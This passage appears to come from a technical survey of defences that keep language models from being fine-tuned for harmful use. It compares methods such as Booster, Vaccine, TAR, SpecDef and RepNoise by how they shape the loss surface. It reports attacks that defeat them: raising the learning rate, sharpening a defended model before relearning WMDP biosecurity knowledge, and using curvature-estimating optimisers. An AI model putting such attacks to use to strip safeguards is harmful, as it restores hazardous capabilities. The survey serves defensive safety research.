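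Booster and BECON's plateau term aim for something like a flat loss surface, where the gradient is small and a fine-tuning step gains little. SpecDef instead makes the surface curve so sharply that a step of ordinary size overshoots.

MLAC targets neither term. Its objective depends on the loss that remains after the whole simulated attack, and TAR's depends on the entropy. After 64 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, the remaining loss is below one millionth in the original bowl and 0.44 in the stretched one, while in the squeezed one it has diverged. Either change would look like a success to a defender who simulated only this learning rate. But at $\eta = 10$, the attacker reaches the bottom of the stretched bowl as quickly as it reached the bottom of the original at $\eta = 0.1$, so it matters which learning rates the defender simulates.

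Perturbation methods begin with a different loss, the one that is low when the model behaves safely. For a shift $\delta$ in the weights, this loss rises by about

$$g_s\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_s\,\delta,$$

where $g_s$ and $H_s$ are its own gradient and Hessian. The defender wants this rise to be small for every $\delta$ up to a fixed length. Vaccine applies the same idea to shifts in the activations.

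In sharpness-aware unlearning, the two expansions meet. Its forget loss is $\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ compares the current probability of a hazardous text with its original probability. Write $L_h$ for minus the logarithm of the current probability. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla\ell_f = -\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla L_h.$$

For a single text, the worst disturbance to the safeguard therefore points in exactly the same direction as the harmful training step that Booster simulates. The methods differ in the fraction that multiplies the harmful gradient, which equals 1 at the start of unlearning and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less likely. Sharpness-aware unlearning can reduce its penalty by making the text still less likely, even if the harmful gradient stays the same size, whereas Booster's penalty falls only if the simulated step reduces the harmful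 loss by less.

### Flat or sharp?

Some methods flatten the loss surface and others sharpen it. They conflict less than they seem to, because they act on different losses. Vaccine flattens the loss on safe answers, so that a shift in the model leaves refusals intact. Booster flattens the loss on harmful data, so that a training step on that data lowers the loss only slightly. SpecDef sharpens the loss on all data.

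Flat and sharp directions can also reinforce each other. With one parameter, an attacker can defeat either change by adjusting the learning rate, as the table shows. Suppose instead that a model has two parameters, one with the squeezed bowl and one with the stretched bowl. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes the squeezed parameter diverge. Just below that rate, halving the stretched parameter's share of the loss takes about 1,700 steps, compared with four in the original bowl at $\eta = 0.1$. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 10,000 here. This combination protects the model only if the harmful task depends on the flat direction and the attacker cannot rescale the two directions separately.

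SpecDef still conflicts with Vaccine because it also sharpens the loss on safe answers. A small shift that Vaccine would train a model to withstand can therefore ruin a model protected with SpecDef.

Rosati and colleagues checked whether earlier defences had been raising curvature unintentionally. They compared the weight matrices of defended models with those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found almost the same singular values, none above about 15. At the start of an attack, the defended models often had larger gradients than the undefended one. But when RepNoise and NPO resisted the attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing. They conclude that these defences work mainly by making the loss locally flat on the harmful data.

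To test this, they used a mild version of SpecDef as an attack, sharpening the defended models without changing their outputs. The table shows how many relearning steps the models needed to pass 60% accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, with the final accuracy in brackets. Runs stopped at 510 steps.

| Model | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 510 (45.9%) | 26 (63.0%) |
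| NPO with SAM | 510 (41.2%) | 70 (61.0%) |
| TAR | 510 (30.2%) | 70 (51.0%, with at least one collapse) |
| Undefended | 100 (60.8%) | 20 (63.1%) |

Sharpening also made the undefended model learn five times as fast, so some of the effect does not come from the defences. However, RepNoise learned at least 19 times as fast, which supports the explanation. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ in the main sweep had a similar effect on RepNoise and on NPO with SAM, as one would expect of a flat surface. The evidence for TAR is weaker because of the collapse.

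Attacks with optimisers that estimate curvature gave mixed results. Retraining with Sophia took 40 steps for the RepNoise model and 86 for the TAR model, compared with 26 for the undefended model. With AdaHessian, every attack on TAR ended in collapse, with accuracy near chance. Rosati and colleagues did not include Vaccine or Booster in these tests, so it is unknown whether either creates the same kind of flatness.

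### What each method needs and offers

The table compares one meta-learning method, one perturbation method, Booster, which lies between them, and two curvature methods.

| | TAR | Vaccine | Booster | BECON | SpecDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data needed | Hazardous text or harmful answers | Harmful requests with safe answers | Harmful answers | Harmful answers | None |
| Attack steps simulated | 64 | None | 1 | 1 | None |
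| Length of developers' main attack | Usually 500 steps | 4,000 steps | 2,000 steps | Up to 100 epochs with open weights | Up to 510 steps |
| Attacker assumed | Holder of the weights with limited compute | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Either | Someone not trying to break the defence |
| Training cost | 48,000 simulated attack steps on eight GPUs | Twice ordinary alignment | 3.4 times ordinary alignment | About twice TAR's time in one comparison | Seconds |
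| Harmless fine-tuning | Worked in one test | Slightly less accurate on film reviews | No loss on film reviews | Slightly less accurate on mathematics | Blocked |
| Guarantee | None | None for real attacks | None | Limit on the attacker's progress, for strongly convex losses | Minimum curvature, but no minimum number of attack steps |

The developers used different models and hardware, so the methods' computing requirements can be compared only roughly. The methods differ most clearly in how they use data. SpecDef needs no harmful examples but blocks all fine-tuning, while the others use examples to determine which fine-tuning to block, so they may not protect against attacks that use different data.

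The linear method in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* is an exception, since it needs the harmful task's inputs but not the answers. This is because the Hessian of a squared error depends only on the inputs. The method therefore cannot distinguish between two tasks that share the same inputs, such as the profession and gender tasks in MLAC's experiment. In a chat model, each word of a harmful answer becomes part of the input for the next, so the inputs give the defender more information.

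### RepNoise, SEAM and CTRAP

Some defences, such as RepNoise, don't fit neatly into the three families. RepNoise raises the loss on harmful text and trains the model's activations on that text to resemble random noise, to leave later layers with no useful information about it. Its training does not simulate an attack, use a worst-case disturbance or include a curvature term. But the small gradients in experiments by Rosati and colleagues suggest that its effect resembles a plateau. RepNoise therefore fits the curvature family only if defences are classified by what the attacker encounters rather than by how the defender trains.

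SEAM acts on a quantity that does not appear in the expansion of the harmful loss. A harmful step changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

$$-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_c,$$

where $g_h$ is the harmful gradient and $g_c$ the gradient of the ordinary loss. Suppose both have length 1 and $\eta = 0.1$. If they are perpendicular, the ordinary loss stays the same to first order. If they point in opposite directions, it rises by 0.1, so the attacker damages the model with every step. SEAM trains the gradients towards this second case. The difficulty is that they have to be exactly opposite. At any smaller angle, some direction still lowers both losses at once, so an attacker could in principle make the model more harmful without weakening it.

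Like Booster, CTRAP simulates a harmful fine-tuning step, but with a different goal. After one such step, it trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. Its method is close to meta-learning, but CTRAP is meant to let the attack proceed and ruin the model, whereas MLAC and TAR are meant to stop the attacker from learning.

Meta-learning and perturbation methods also overlap more than their names suggest. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduced Patcher, groups TAR with Vaccine, Booster and AntiDote as "perturbation-aware training". A good argument for this grouping is that TAR treats the shift $\delta$ from its simulated attack as a constant, so its update uses the gradient at $\theta+\delta$, as SAM's does. The exact meta-gradient would distinguish TAR from these methods, but TAR omits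 it. The methods still differ in how they obtain $\delta$. SAM computes it from one gradient and limits its length, TAR obtains it from 64 steps of fine-tuning, and Patcher obtains it from 300 steps and reuses it.

### Two strategies and four templates

Zloczower and colleagues divide the field differently. They first group defences by how they are meant to defeat the attacker, either by keeping the model from learning harmful behaviour (anchoring) or by making it lose general ability as it learns (self-destruction). They then sort fifteen defences by the form of the training loss.

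| Template | What the defender trains for | Strategy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment | Safety under any change of limited size | Anchoring | Vaccine, sharpness-aware unlearning, AntiDote |
| Information removal | Activations that carry little information about harmful text | Anchoring | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A chosen property after a simulated attack | Either | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
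| Coupling | Loss of general ability as harmful training succeeds | Self-destruction | SEAM, SDD |

This scheme better classifies awkward cases such as RepNoise and SEAM, and it shows that CTRAP and TAR share a look-ahead template despite their opposite goals. Both add a penalty $R(\theta')$ to the ordinary loss, where $\theta'$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack. In an anchoring defence such as TAR, $R$ is low when the attacked model still refuses, whereas in a self-destructing defence such as CTRAP, $R$ is low when that model has become useless.

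But the templates overlap. Zloczower and colleagues list Antibody under look-ahead in their table and also mention it under robust alignment in their text. They write that every defence in the survey includes a term for preserving general ability, but Vaccine's objective contains only safe answers to harmful requests.

The larger gap is in curvature methods. Zloczower and colleagues cite the 2025 version of SpecDef among methods that reshape the loss surface, but none of the fifteen defences in their table aims to raise curvature or the condition number. The current version of SpecDef could not have a loss template, because it rewrites the weights by a formula and has no training loss. The three-family division includes SpecDef and shows that the defence depends on how the attacker's optimiser behaves.

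SpecDef also shows why a defence's intended strategy and its observed outcome need separate labels. Its theory would make it an anchoring defence, but in most of the tests where it succeeded, the model collapsed.
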